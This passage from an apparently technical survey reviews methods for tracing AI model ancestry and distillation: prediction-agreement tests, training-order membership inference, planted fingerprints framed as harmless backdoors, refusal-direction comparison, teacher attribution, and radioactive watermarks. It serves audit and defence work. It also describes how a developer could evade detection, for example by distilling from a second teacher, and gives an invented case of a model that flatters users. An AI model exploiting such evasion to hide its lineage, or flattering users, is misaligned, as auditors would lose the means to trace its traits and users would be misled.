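Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced a false positive with this test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and data order are public. Pythia's developers trained Pythia-1.4b on the Pile, a large text collection, and separately trained Pythia-1.4b-deduped on the same collection without the duplicates.

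The two separately trained models chose the same next token for 79.8% of the prompts. A genuine fine-tune of Pythia-1.4b agreed with it on 77.1%, and the ten control models agreed with it on between 48.8% and 64.5%. The agreement test gave the two models a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, so it would have wrongly identified one as the parent of the other. The prompts were passages from the Pile, which probably made the agreement higher than it would have been with ordinary sentences.

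Even so, the example exposes a weakness in the test, because the p-value accounts for chance in selecting prompts but not for an unsuitable set of controls. Adding another model trained separately on the Pile might well have prevented the error, but an auditor can't choose such a control if the developers keep their training data secret. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that the test can mistake similar training data for descent, and that only experiments can show how often this happens.

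PhyloLM, which Bin Adil and Aamir list as a behavioural method, builds family trees of models from their outputs alone. It presumably has the same difficulty, since a tree based on how similar the models' answers are would tend to put the two Pythia models next to each other.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that needs no controls. Language models remember text from late in training better than text from early in training, because later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random and specific to one training run. If a suspect gives higher probabilities to passages from late in model A's training than to earlier ones, the suspect has some connection with that run.

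The auditor takes n passages from A's training data. For each passage x, the auditor obtains its probability under the suspect, p(x), and under an unrelated reference model, p₀(x). The statistic is the rank correlation between

log(p(x) / p₀(x)) and the passage's position in A's training.

Dividing by the reference model's probability corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others. In the experiments, this reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten.

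If the suspect has no connection with A's training run, every order of the passages is equally likely and the p-value is exact, even if the suspect trained on the same text. The test gave correct results for the Pythia models, with a p-value of 0.96 for Pythia-1.4b-deduped against the training order of the other version. It also suggested that a model published as Pythia-2.8b-deduped had trained on the data with duplicates, since the p-value for that data's order was about 10⁻⁶⁰, while the documented order gave no significant correlation.

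The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a correlation r near 0 measured over n passages, r√n is roughly a z-score. If r is 0.01, then 10,000 passages give a z-score of 1, which is not statistically significant, but a million passages give a z-score of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The researchers tested 29 fine-tunes of Pythia models and 12 models derived from OLMo. For all but four of the Pythia fine-tunes, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for at least one of the training orders they tried. All the OLMo p-values were below 10⁻⁴. The test clearly missed three fine-tunes, with p-values of 0.64, 0.33 and 0.027. All three came from the smallest Pythia models in the experiment and had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text.

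The paper isn't entirely clear about how many queries these results took. The main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia, while the appendix gives 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each. For a commercial service, the researchers estimate that 64 million tokens would usually be enough for a p-value below 0.001. That would have cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

This estimate assumes the service returns token probabilities. If it returns only text, the auditor can send the beginning of a passage and check whether the answer continues with the right token. With 3 million passages and one answer per passage, this test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo-7B. Using four answers per passage lowered it to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

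The main obstacle is that the auditor needs the predecessor's training data in the order it was used, and hardly any commercial developer publishes that. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. An outside auditor would also need proof that the order is genuine, because a dishonest claimant could query the suspect first, sort the passages by the probabilities it gives them, and present the result as the training order. Developers could rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the order before the suspect is released. The hash is a short code that commits them to the order without revealing it.

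A positive result also doesn't show how the suspect model is connected to A. The null hypothesis is that the suspect has no connection of any kind with A's training run, so this test, unlike the exact test on weights, might also link A to a model that had only trained on A's text. The experiments covered only models that had inherited weights.

### Testing a text without querying the model

Sometimes the auditor cannot query the suspect model and has only samples of its output, such as posts from a social media account. Models tend to repeat phrases from their training data, especially recent data. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore searched the training data for strings of up to eight tokens that also appeared in the text, and checked whether the matches came disproportionately from late in training.

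Testing ancestry from a model's answers alone takes a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. After 10% more training, it was 0.044 even with 19.2 million tokens.

A second version needs far less text but more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times from a late checkpoint, using the same data in a different order each time. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies.

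With very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The researchers also tried the test on three existing versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values of 0.06 or more. Fine-tuning is a serious problem for this version of the test. In the experiments with small models, the test stopped working once the suspect model had trained further on about 1% as many documents as the original run.

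### Searching for revealing prompts

Instead of sending thousands of ordinary prompts, an auditor can search for unusual ones to which only the predecessor and its descendants respond in a particular way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, do this with a method called LLMPrint. They pick two tokens at random and look for a string of tokens that makes the base model slightly prefer the first as the start of its answer. The string follows a fixed instruction to output a random word. The search replaces one token of the string at a time and minimises

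−log σ(d) + α|d|

Here d is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, and σ(d) is the probability that it would pick the first if it had to choose between them. The first term rewards a strong preference and the second penalises it. For α below 0.5, the two terms balance at σ(d) = 1 − α. If α is 0.4, for example, the target is a prompt on which the model favours the first token by 60 to 40. A third term keeps all other tokens unlikely, so that further training doesn't easily push one of them to the top.

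A preference this slight is specific to the base model, but further training can reverse it. LLMPrint therefore combines many prompts and counts the preferences the suspect model shares. An unrelated model will share some by chance, so the researchers set the cut-off using models known to be unrelated. They tested five base models against 463 models with further training and 230 quantised ones, and report high detection rates with almost no false positives.

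The auditor needs the predecessor's weights to run the search, but only text output from the suspect model. Token probabilities make the check more accurate, and without them the auditor has to repeat each prompt.

### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also prepare for such a test by training a recognisable behaviour, or fingerprint, into a model before release. Usually the developer teaches the model to give a secret answer to a secret question, which is technically a harmless backdoor. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) explains that a developer can design a planted fingerprint to survive later changes to the model, but planting it may damage the model, whereas relying on natural behaviour avoids that risk.

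In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that secret questions look odd and that rewriting the question or filtering the answer can break the link between the two. Their method, PROSE, instead teaches a model to organise its conclusions in a particular way whenever it answers questions in one field, such as medicine. The fingerprint is how the parts of a sentence relate to each other, such as the clinical evidence and the diagnosis, so the wording can vary.

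To check a suspect, the owner asks M new questions in that field and counts the conclusions with the secret structure. Some will have it by accident. If this happens with probability at most p₀, and the owner accepts a false positive rate of α for the whole test, the cut-off is

M·p₀ + √((M/2)·ln(1/α))

With 100 questions, p₀ = 0.0295 and α = 0.001, the threshold is 2.95 + 18.58, which rounds up to 22. The researchers detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and test condition and saw no false positives among models without it.

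The fingerprint also passed to student models trained only on the fingerprinted model's text, even when just 5% of that text came from the chosen field. Such a fingerprint can therefore reveal distillation, though a positive result would not distinguish a student from a fine-tune. An outside auditor can use it only if the developer planted it in time and shares the secret.

### The refusal direction

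In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) derive a fingerprint from how a model internally separates harmful from harmless requests. They run both kinds of request through the model and average the internal values at the last token for each kind. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space. They average this direction across the middle layers and compare models by the cosine similarity of their averaged directions.

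Despite the paper's title, the method requires access to both models' weights, because no ordinary service reveals internal values. The fingerprint also depends on more than behaviour. Models from different companies refuse many of the same requests, yet the average similarity among eight independently trained models was below 0.01 in magnitude. If this is because separate training runs arrange their internal values differently, the rotation that hid Vicuna's origin from HuRef should also hide it from this method. Xu and Sheng propose a version in which the owner of a closed model publishes a hash of its fingerprint with a cryptographic proof that the fingerprint came from the real weights, but this would require the suspect model's owner to cooperate.

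With access to the weights, the method correctly matched all 76 derived models to one of six families. Similarity to the base model was at least 0.97 after quantisation and between 0.67 and 0.79 after merging. Training that removed a model's safeguards lowered similarity to about 0.5, which could alert an auditor to tampering. A pruned Llama model had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other Llama derivatives.

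DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, listed under distillation, scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against the Llama derivatives other than the pruned one. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Llama weights on text from its own R1 model, so these scores reflect the Llama ancestry, and an auditor can't learn anything about R1 from them.

### What each method needs, and how they compare

The methods differ a great deal in what they require:

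| Method | Access to the suspect | What the auditor needs from the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | text answers | text answers, and suitable control models |
| Training order, by query (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | token probabilities, or text answers | training data in order |
| Training order, from text (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | text it has already produced | training data in order, plus a large index or retraining |
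| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | text answers, preferably with token probabilities | weights |
| PROSE (Sun and colleagues) | text answers | a fingerprint planted before release, and its secret |
| Refusal direction (Xu and Sheng) | weights | weights |

The published success rates for these methods come from different models and different tasks. Xu and Sheng compared several methods on 48 derived models and report 100% success for three that use weights, against 52.1% and 58.3% for two planted fingerprints. But success for the weight-based methods only meant picking the right base model out of six, while success for the fingerprints meant drawing out a secret answer.

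The survey "SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting" (2025) introduced a shared benchmark, LeaFBench, to make comparisons fairer. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), LeaFBench has 149 models and configurations built from 7 base models. They include fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, as well as unchanged models running with different system prompts or with document search.

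*AdaptPrint* (2026) describes LLMmap, one method tested on LeaFBench, as looking for questions that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently. Another method, Model Equality Testing, compares the overall distribution of two models' answers. It seems better suited to detecting that a provider has swapped one model for another than to finding descendants, since fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers.

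*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts LeaFBench to models that accept images as well as text. One of its measures is how many related pairs a method finds at a false positive rate of 1%. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) alter each prompt slightly in several ways and compare how the two models' answers change. They report that, on LeaFBench, this consistently beats earlier methods that need only answers and no training.

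### Further training, system prompts and deliberate removal

The training-order test has the best evidence that it still works after further training. After further training doubled a Pythia checkpoint's total steps, the test still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. For an OLMo model trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, the p-value was still below 10⁻⁴, though the test used 256 million tokens of queries.

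System prompts, the hidden instructions that a provider puts before each user's message, change a model's answers without changing its weights. They probably affect the next-token test most. A chat service that receives half a sentence may ask what the user wants instead of completing it, and then the first token reveals little about the base model.

Jin and colleagues designed ProFLingo in 2024 to work despite system prompts. But Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that it gave two versions of Mistral-7B, which they regard as independently trained, a higher similarity score than it gave the first version and any of its fine-tunes.

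Few of these experiments involve anyone trying to hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues explicitly leave out developers who know about the test and alter their model's outputs to defeat it. Sun and colleagues test rewritten questions and answers, but they assume the adversary doesn't know the secret structures.

Hu and colleagues point out that most of the descendants LLMPrint missed had lost much of their general ability. Kuditipudi and colleagues make the same point about their three misses, arguing that a developer can escape detection only by making the model much worse. This argument is reasonable in a licensing dispute, where a ruined copy has little commercial value. However, the damage was presumably accidental, and someone who set out to remove a fingerprint might find a way to do it without harming the model. The argument is also less reassuring for a safety audit, because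 a model can become worse at predicting ordinary text and still carry its predecessor's backdoor.

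## Identifying which model wrote the training text

The tests so far mostly look for inherited weights, but a student distilled from an unrelated model inherits none of its teacher's weights. Each training step updates the student's weights using only their current values and the training text, so the teacher may even have a different architecture and tokenizer. Comparing weights can therefore identify the base model a student started from, but not its teacher.

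The student does acquire some of the teacher's tendency to put certain words after others. An auditor can look for this tendency in the text the student writes, or in the probabilities the student assigns to text the teacher wrote. The teacher's developer can also make the search easier by planting a watermark, a statistical pattern in everything the teacher writes.

### Grammatical habits

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, asked which model in a list of possible teachers (the candidate pool) wrote a student model's training text, a formulation that later work adopted. They distilled GPT-2, a small model from 2019, separately from each of five open models, on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions.

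The obvious methods failed to identify the teacher. Students' texts were hardly more similar to their own teacher's texts than to other candidates' texts. Checking which candidate gave the student's text the highest probability didn't help either, since Gemma, for example, gave low probabilities to summaries by its own student.

Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the tired nurse slept" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each candidate teacher from the 50 most common patterns of four tags. On the students' texts, the classifier picked the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper's text and its table give slightly different figures. The gain over counting short sequences of ordinary words was often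 small, and the researchers call the practical implications "a bit unclear".

### Comparing the student with an earlier version of itself

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much clearer results by adding a reference checkpoint. Their method measures how much better the student predicts each candidate's text than the reference does:

1. Choose a set of prompts, which need not be the ones used in the distillation, and have every candidate answer them.
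2. Calculate the average of −log(probability) per token for each answer, once under the student (ℓ_S) and once under the reference (ℓ_R). This average is the loss, and a lower loss means a better prediction.
3. Score the answer as ℓ_R − ℓ_S, and average the scores for each candidate.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose that a student learned from teacher B, and that the auditor doesn't know this and tests three candidates:

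| Candidate | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The score is highest for B, but an auditor using raw likelihood would pick A, because the student predicts A's text best. A writes short, formulaic answers that almost any model predicts well, including the reference. B's rambling answers are hard to predict, but the student predicts them much better than it used to, with its typical probability for one of B's tokens rising from about 25% to 37%.

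To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled four small models from three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B) on two sets of mathematical prompts, producing 24 students. They kept the 19 that improved at mathematics and added a fourth model, Gemma-3-27B, to the pool of possible teachers as a decoy. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. Choosing the teacher by raw likelihood was right for 29% of Llama's students and none of the others, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Correcting the likelihood for how compressible the text is gave the right answer for all of Llama's students and none of the others, the same result as picking Llama every time.

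In a run checked every 16 training examples, the method identified all three teachers after only 32 examples. Programming questions worked almost as well as mathematical ones, even on students that had trained only on mathematics.

These conditions were favourable because each student had one teacher and no later training, and the reference was the exact model from which the student started. A poor reference can make the method fail. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama (one already trained to follow requests) and taught by GPT-OSS, the method identified the teacher every time with an instruction-tuned reference and never with a base model without this tuning. An unusual prompt can also disguise a teacher. When the researchers had Llama write its answers in a special format, the method identified Llama as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidates a few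 of the student's own answers first raised this to three.

The method also worked on seven public models whose documented teacher was DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, ranking R1 first among ten candidates for each. Six were DeepSeek's own distillations of R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which outside researchers had trained on R1's text.

However, R1 came first for none of them when the test used only its final answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on one prompt set the answer averaged fewer than 300 of about 5,100 words. This seriously limits the test, because many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that distillers can extract hidden reasoning anyway, or recover much of its value by expanding the answers and summaries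 that providers do show. Hiding the reasoning may therefore hinder outside auditors more than it hinders distillers.

The auditor also needs the probabilities that the student gives to text it didn't write, so the method is mostly limited to models with public weights.

### Testing whether the teacher is in the pool at all

Some candidate always has the highest average score, even when the true teacher is not on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore also look at the margin δ, the difference between the two highest average scores. In the invented example, δ is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If the auditor had left B out, C would have come first with a margin of only 0.05.

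The test asks whether the margin exceeds a threshold τ by more than chance would explain. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between the top two candidates across N prompts, then

t = (δ − τ) / (s/√N)

With τ = 0.067, s = 0.5 and N = 200, the example gives t = 0.233/0.035, or about 6.6, which is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers multiply the p-value by the number of rival candidates because they did not choose the leading candidate in advance. They identify a candidate as the teacher only if it passes the test on two separate sets of prompts.

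The difficulty is choosing τ. A value of 0.067 worked best on the researchers' own students. Across 76 trials, half of which had the true teacher removed, it gave the right decision in 65. On the seven public models, the same value was right in 15 of 28 trials, barely better than chance.

Fitting τ to other students of the same teachers worked much better. The full test then detected 13 of the 19 students and six of the seven public models, with no false positives when the true teacher was missing from the pool. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of Llama's seven. When the researchers fitted τ without any students of the true teacher and removed that teacher from the pool, the test gave false positives for five of the 19 students.

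The margin evidently depends more on the teacher than on the student. An auditor who suspects a particular teacher could therefore distill a few small students from it and fit the threshold to them. This would take fairly little compute, since the students in this experiment needed only about 1,000 examples each.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call the results "a preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions", and this caution seems warranted.

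The strongest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Alibaba released a preview version in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the final QwQ-32B followed in March. With the preview as the reference, R1 came first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. This fits the idea that Alibaba trained the final version on R1's text. However, most of the other candidates came out after QwQ-32B, and none of the earlier ones (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) showed its full reasoning as R1 did. If Alibaba's own reinforcement learning had made QwQ reason at greater length, R1 might have come first even if Alibaba hadn't trained on its text.

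For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller base model, and base models failed as references in the team's own checks. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1, would have been a closer match.

The researchers' second test relied on o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. They wrote each o1 answer twice, once normally and once with every special character replaced by a code, such as "\u2022" for a bullet point. A model distilled from o1 should have learned to predict the characters, so the codes should raise its loss relative to the reference. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models that the team had distilled from o1, at most 0.037 for nine models presumably unconnected with o1, and 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1.

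A result more than ten times that of known students is a reason to doubt the test. The result depends heavily on the reference model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.32 when the reference was the smaller GPT-OSS model and 0.83 when it was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Any recent model that handles special characters better than an outdated reference might produce a large gap, whether or not it learned from o1.

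GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL instead for the main test too. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. The team considers this result highly uncertain because those two models may themselves have learned from o1, which would rank too low anyway because its full reasoning is hidden. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. This connection is relevant to interpreting the DeepSeek result, but it is no reason to dismiss the method, which others can rerun on the public models.

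### Attribution without an earlier checkpoint

A model has often had further training by the time anyone audits it, and the version from before the distillation may not be available. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* by returning to grammatical patterns. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers.

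SCOUT gives the student and every candidate model the same prompts and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer. It replaces the words with part-of-speech tags, keeps punctuation and formatting, and counts sequences of three to five tags. It averages the counts for each candidate to form a profile, discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency differs least between candidates, and measures the distance between each of the student's answers and each profile. Some habits are easy to see without the statistics. Llama 3.3 puts headings such as "## Step 1" over its steps, Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and GPT-OSS drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

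These distances are not directly comparable, because some candidates write in a generic way that is close to everybody. SCOUT corrects for this by treating the other candidates as if they were suspects too:

Z = (student's average distance to T − other candidates' average distance to T) / σ

Here T is the candidate under test and σ is the spread of the other candidates' distances to it. Suppose the student's distance is 0.30 to candidate A and 0.40 to candidate B, so A is closer. The other candidates are on average 0.32 from A and 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases. Z is then −0.2 for A and −2.0 for B. The student is about as close to A as the other candidates are, but unusually close to B, so SCOUT picks B. SCOUT abstains if the gap between the two lowest Z values is below a threshold.

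Jang and colleagues tried this on 12 public models descended from two of DeepSeek's R1 distillations. Various groups had trained them further, ten of them without any more text from R1. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, with about ten candidates in the pool:

| Method | Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | Mathematics (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
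| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rawat and colleagues, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, reference already distilled | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 12 to 3 on mathematics follows from how the reference-based score works. If the reference has already learned from R1, subtracting its loss removes the effect the auditor is looking for. In the earlier example, such a reference would have a loss of about 1.00 on B's text instead of 1.40, so B's score would drop from 0.40 to about 0. An auditor can easily make this mistake by taking the oldest available checkpoint without knowing what it was trained on.

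SCOUT's perfect result needs some qualification because all 12 models have the same teacher, R1, which was always in the pool, and the method had to choose a candidate. It did assign the two original Qwen models, from before the distillation, to other candidates, so it doesn't choose R1 every time. Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public models with five different teachers through successive stages of training. At every later stage they checked, including after reinforcement learning, the model's grammar was closer to its teacher's, relative to the other candidates, than before distillation.

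### Absent, multiple and closely related teachers

SCOUT appears to be safer than the reference-based test when the true teacher is missing from the pool. Jang and colleagues trained 19 students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, and fitted the threshold for each student without using any others built on the same base model. SCOUT identified the teachers of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students, while the reference-based test identified 11 and 13. When the true teacher was removed from the pool, SCOUT named no teacher for any student, but the reference-based test wrongly named one for three mathematics students and five conversation students. Jang and colleagues developed SCOUT, and their figures for the reference-based test are somewhat worse than those that Rawat and colleagues reported for a very similar set of mathematics students.

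Students with several teachers are harder to trace, because both methods identify at most one teacher. A student's grammar can still show traces of two. After Dream-7B was trained on answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its grammar became more like that of both models, but the researchers knew which two models to look for.

When a student is trained on two teachers in sequence, the second quickly hides the first. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 answers from another. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a separate experiment with 1,000 answers, they removed the second teacher from the candidate pool to see whether SCOUT would identify the first. By the end of training, it did so in 6 of 18 cases, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. The reference-based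 test also identified the second teacher in 14 of the 18 cases.

This gives a dishonest developer an easy way to hide a teacher, and it need not make the model worse. When the second teacher was the stronger one, the students' median accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points. Kuditipudi and colleagues' argument about inherited weights, that evading detection ruins the model, therefore doesn't carry over to distillation. Rewriting could cause similar trouble, since Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would identify if one model wrote the text and another paraphrased it.

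Any audit that relies only on a model's answers also has limited accuracy. Jang and colleagues prove that if two training histories are equally likely beforehand, such an audit can tell them apart with an accuracy of at most (1 + d)/2, where d measures how much the distribution of answers differs between the two histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If d is 0.1, even the best possible auditor is right only 55% of the time. An abstention from SCOUT therefore doesn't rule out any candidate model as the source of the training text.

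Closely related candidates cause a different kind of error. Jang and colleagues tested seven models that had learned from R1, first with the usual ten candidates and then with the other six R1 students added to the pool. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven with the first pool, but of only one with the second. The reference-based test, with the right reference, still identified R1 for six. A finding based on grammar alone that R1 was the teacher is best read as "R1 or something that learned from R1". This may be enough for an auditor deciding where to look for a trait, but it is too vague to show that a company broke a particular provider's terms.

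### Watermarks that carry over to the student

A watermark avoids the problem of similar teachers because no other model has the same secret key. In one common design, the key and the preceding few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" and a "red" list at each position, and the teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that students trained on watermarked text also choose green tokens more often, and called such watermarks radioactive.

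If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each position, and g of the T tokens that the auditor scores are green, the usual statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green. An unrelated model would produce 5,000 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so z is 4 and the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The key is random and secret, so similar training data would not make an unrelated model favour the green tokens.

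*TextSeal* (2026), a later paper by Sander's group, describes how the test works on a student with open weights. The auditor feeds the watermarked training text into the student and scores the token it predicts as most likely at each position. With only query access, the auditor has to score text the student generates instead. This is much weaker, because the student learned to favour certain tokens after particular sequences, and those sequences may rarely appear in the text it generates.

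te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark into the teacher's weights, so that it would survive even if someone stole the model. Their method works on models that consist partly of many small sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. They trained three experts to favour green tokens and kept secret which three they were. To test distillation, they had the watermarked teacher write 40,000 texts and fine-tuned an ordinary Llama model on them. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was a DeepSeek model. As a control, the team trained students on text from the same teachers without the watermark, and the detector flagged only 1.4% and 1.3% of theirs.

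This comparison is well designed because the control students learned from almost the same teacher and differ only in the watermark. But the percentages count texts, not students, so they don't mean that the method would catch 80% of distilled models. The evidence about a single student may well be stronger than the percentages suggest, since an auditor can usually collect many texts. The detector would flag about eight of ten texts from a student of a watermarked teacher, and usually none of ten from a control. Paraphrasing is the main weakness. The detector caught only 35% and 57% of the teachers' own texts after another model had rewritten them.

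The newest results do count students. Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained 1,200 students on watermarked mathematical reasoning and queried them for text only. Their test compares the real key with decoy keys that the teacher never used in public:

1. The teacher answers a set of prompts under the real key and again under each of, say, 999 decoys. The suspect answers similar prompts.
2. For each batch of text, the auditor calculates the direction in which training on it would move the weights of a small, unrelated model.
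3. The auditor removes the parts of these directions that text from unwatermarked models shares, since they reflect the subject and format.
4. The auditor ranks the keys by how well their direction matches the suspect's. If the real key comes first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

If the suspect model never trained on the watermarked text, the real key is equivalent to any other random key. The test's false positive rate is therefore exact, as it is when shuffling hidden units to test for shared weights.

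At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on a window of one token and 45% when it depended on three. The query-only test of Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning after the distillation did not prevent detection, but further training on ordinary text weakened it. The watermark was still easy to identify in the weights after that training, so open weights help here too.

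*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a teacher model can also leave a watermark in a student using only the scores it gives. The student never receives an answer from the teacher, but it learns to prefer certain answer formats and solution strategies. The watermark remains detectable after further training, though a deliberate attempt to remove it weakens it more. If this holds outside the laboratory, it would give auditors a way to detect one of the routes of influence between models that otherwise leave almost no trace.

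All of these tests depend on the provider, who has to plant the watermark in advance and either run the test or share the key. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. Watermarks therefore can't help with accusations about earlier models. Positive results will also become harder to interpret as watermarked text spreads across the web, because a developer could train on it by accident. A positive result would still show that the student trained on the teacher's text, but not that anyone intended to distil the teacher.

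### Query logs as evidence

Providers that accuse others of distilling their models have so far relied largely on their own logs, as Anthropic did when it accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026. Rawat and colleagues cite press reports that an OpenAI memo made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and that Google said attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on distillation. China has denied the accusations.

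Unlike the methods above, logs don't depend on how the student writes, so a second teacher can't mask the first. But logs show only that the exchanges took place. If the student's developer denies training on the answers, that is hard to disprove with logs alone.

Combining the logs with the reference-based score could make the evidence much stronger. The provider could compare how well the suspect predicts the answers sent to the suspicious accounts with how well it predicts answers that the same model wrote to similar prompts but never sent to anyone. If the suspect had merely come to resemble Claude, for instance by training on web pages that quote it, it should predict both sets about equally well. If it trained on the logged answers, its predictions should have improved more on those, relative to its reference checkpoint. The effect on any one answer may be tiny, but even a small average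 difference would be detectable across millions of exchanges. An independent auditor could run this test if the suspect's weights were public and the provider handed over both sets of answers. The provider would need to commit to the two sets beforehand, so it could not choose them to fit the result.

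## Records of where synthetic training data came from

If a student model's developer records which model wrote each part of the training text and shares that record, an auditor doesn't have to infer the teacher from its style or watermark. The record can also cover the filters applied to the text, which rarely leave detectable traces in the student. Reading the training data can't replace these records, because a trait can pass to the student through text that has no visible connection with it.

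### What a useful record contains

In the invented case from the start, a developer fine-tuned model A on 50,000 answers from model C, and the result, model B, flattered its users. The developer's notes might describe this data as "50,000 synthetic answers, generated with C". That puts C in B's lineage, but an auditor who wants to know where the flattery came from needs more. A short record could look like this:

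| Field | Sample entry | Question the auditor can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | C, checkpoint of 3 March 2026 | Does this version of C flatter? |
| Its base model | C-base 2 | Could the flattery come from further back? |
| System prompt | "You are an encouraging business coach." | Did the instructions cause the flattery? |
| Sampling settings | temperature (randomness) 0.8, four answers per question | Would new answers produced in the same way also flatter? |
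| Filters and judges | kept the answer of the four that model D scored highest | Did the selection favour flattery? |
| Dates | generated 10–14 March 2026 | Which version of C was in service? |
| File hash | SHA-256, 41b7… | Does the auditor have the same file? |
| Training stage | fine-tuning, second stage of three | Which checkpoints of B are worth comparing? |

The system prompt and the judge are easy to leave out of the record, and either could explain the flattery. If C flatters only when prompted to be encouraging, an auditor who tests it without that prompt will find no flattery and may wrongly clear the data. D's selection can also make flattery much more common. Suppose 20% of C's answers flatter, and D picks a flattering answer whenever at least one of the four is flattering. D will then pick a flattering answer for 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the questions, so flattery will be about three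 times as common in the training data as in C's answers.

A model's name may not identify the checkpoint that generated the data, because providers sometimes update the model behind a service without notice. If the model is closed, a developer training on its outputs can't compute a hash of its weights and may not know its base model. The dates the data was generated then matter most, because the provider can look up which checkpoint was answering requests on those days.

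An auditor can use the training stage to find the last checkpoint before B was trained on C's answers. Rawat and colleagues' method for identifying a teacher needs this checkpoint as its reference, and it mostly failed when the reference had already been trained on the teacher's outputs.

### Formats that can hold it

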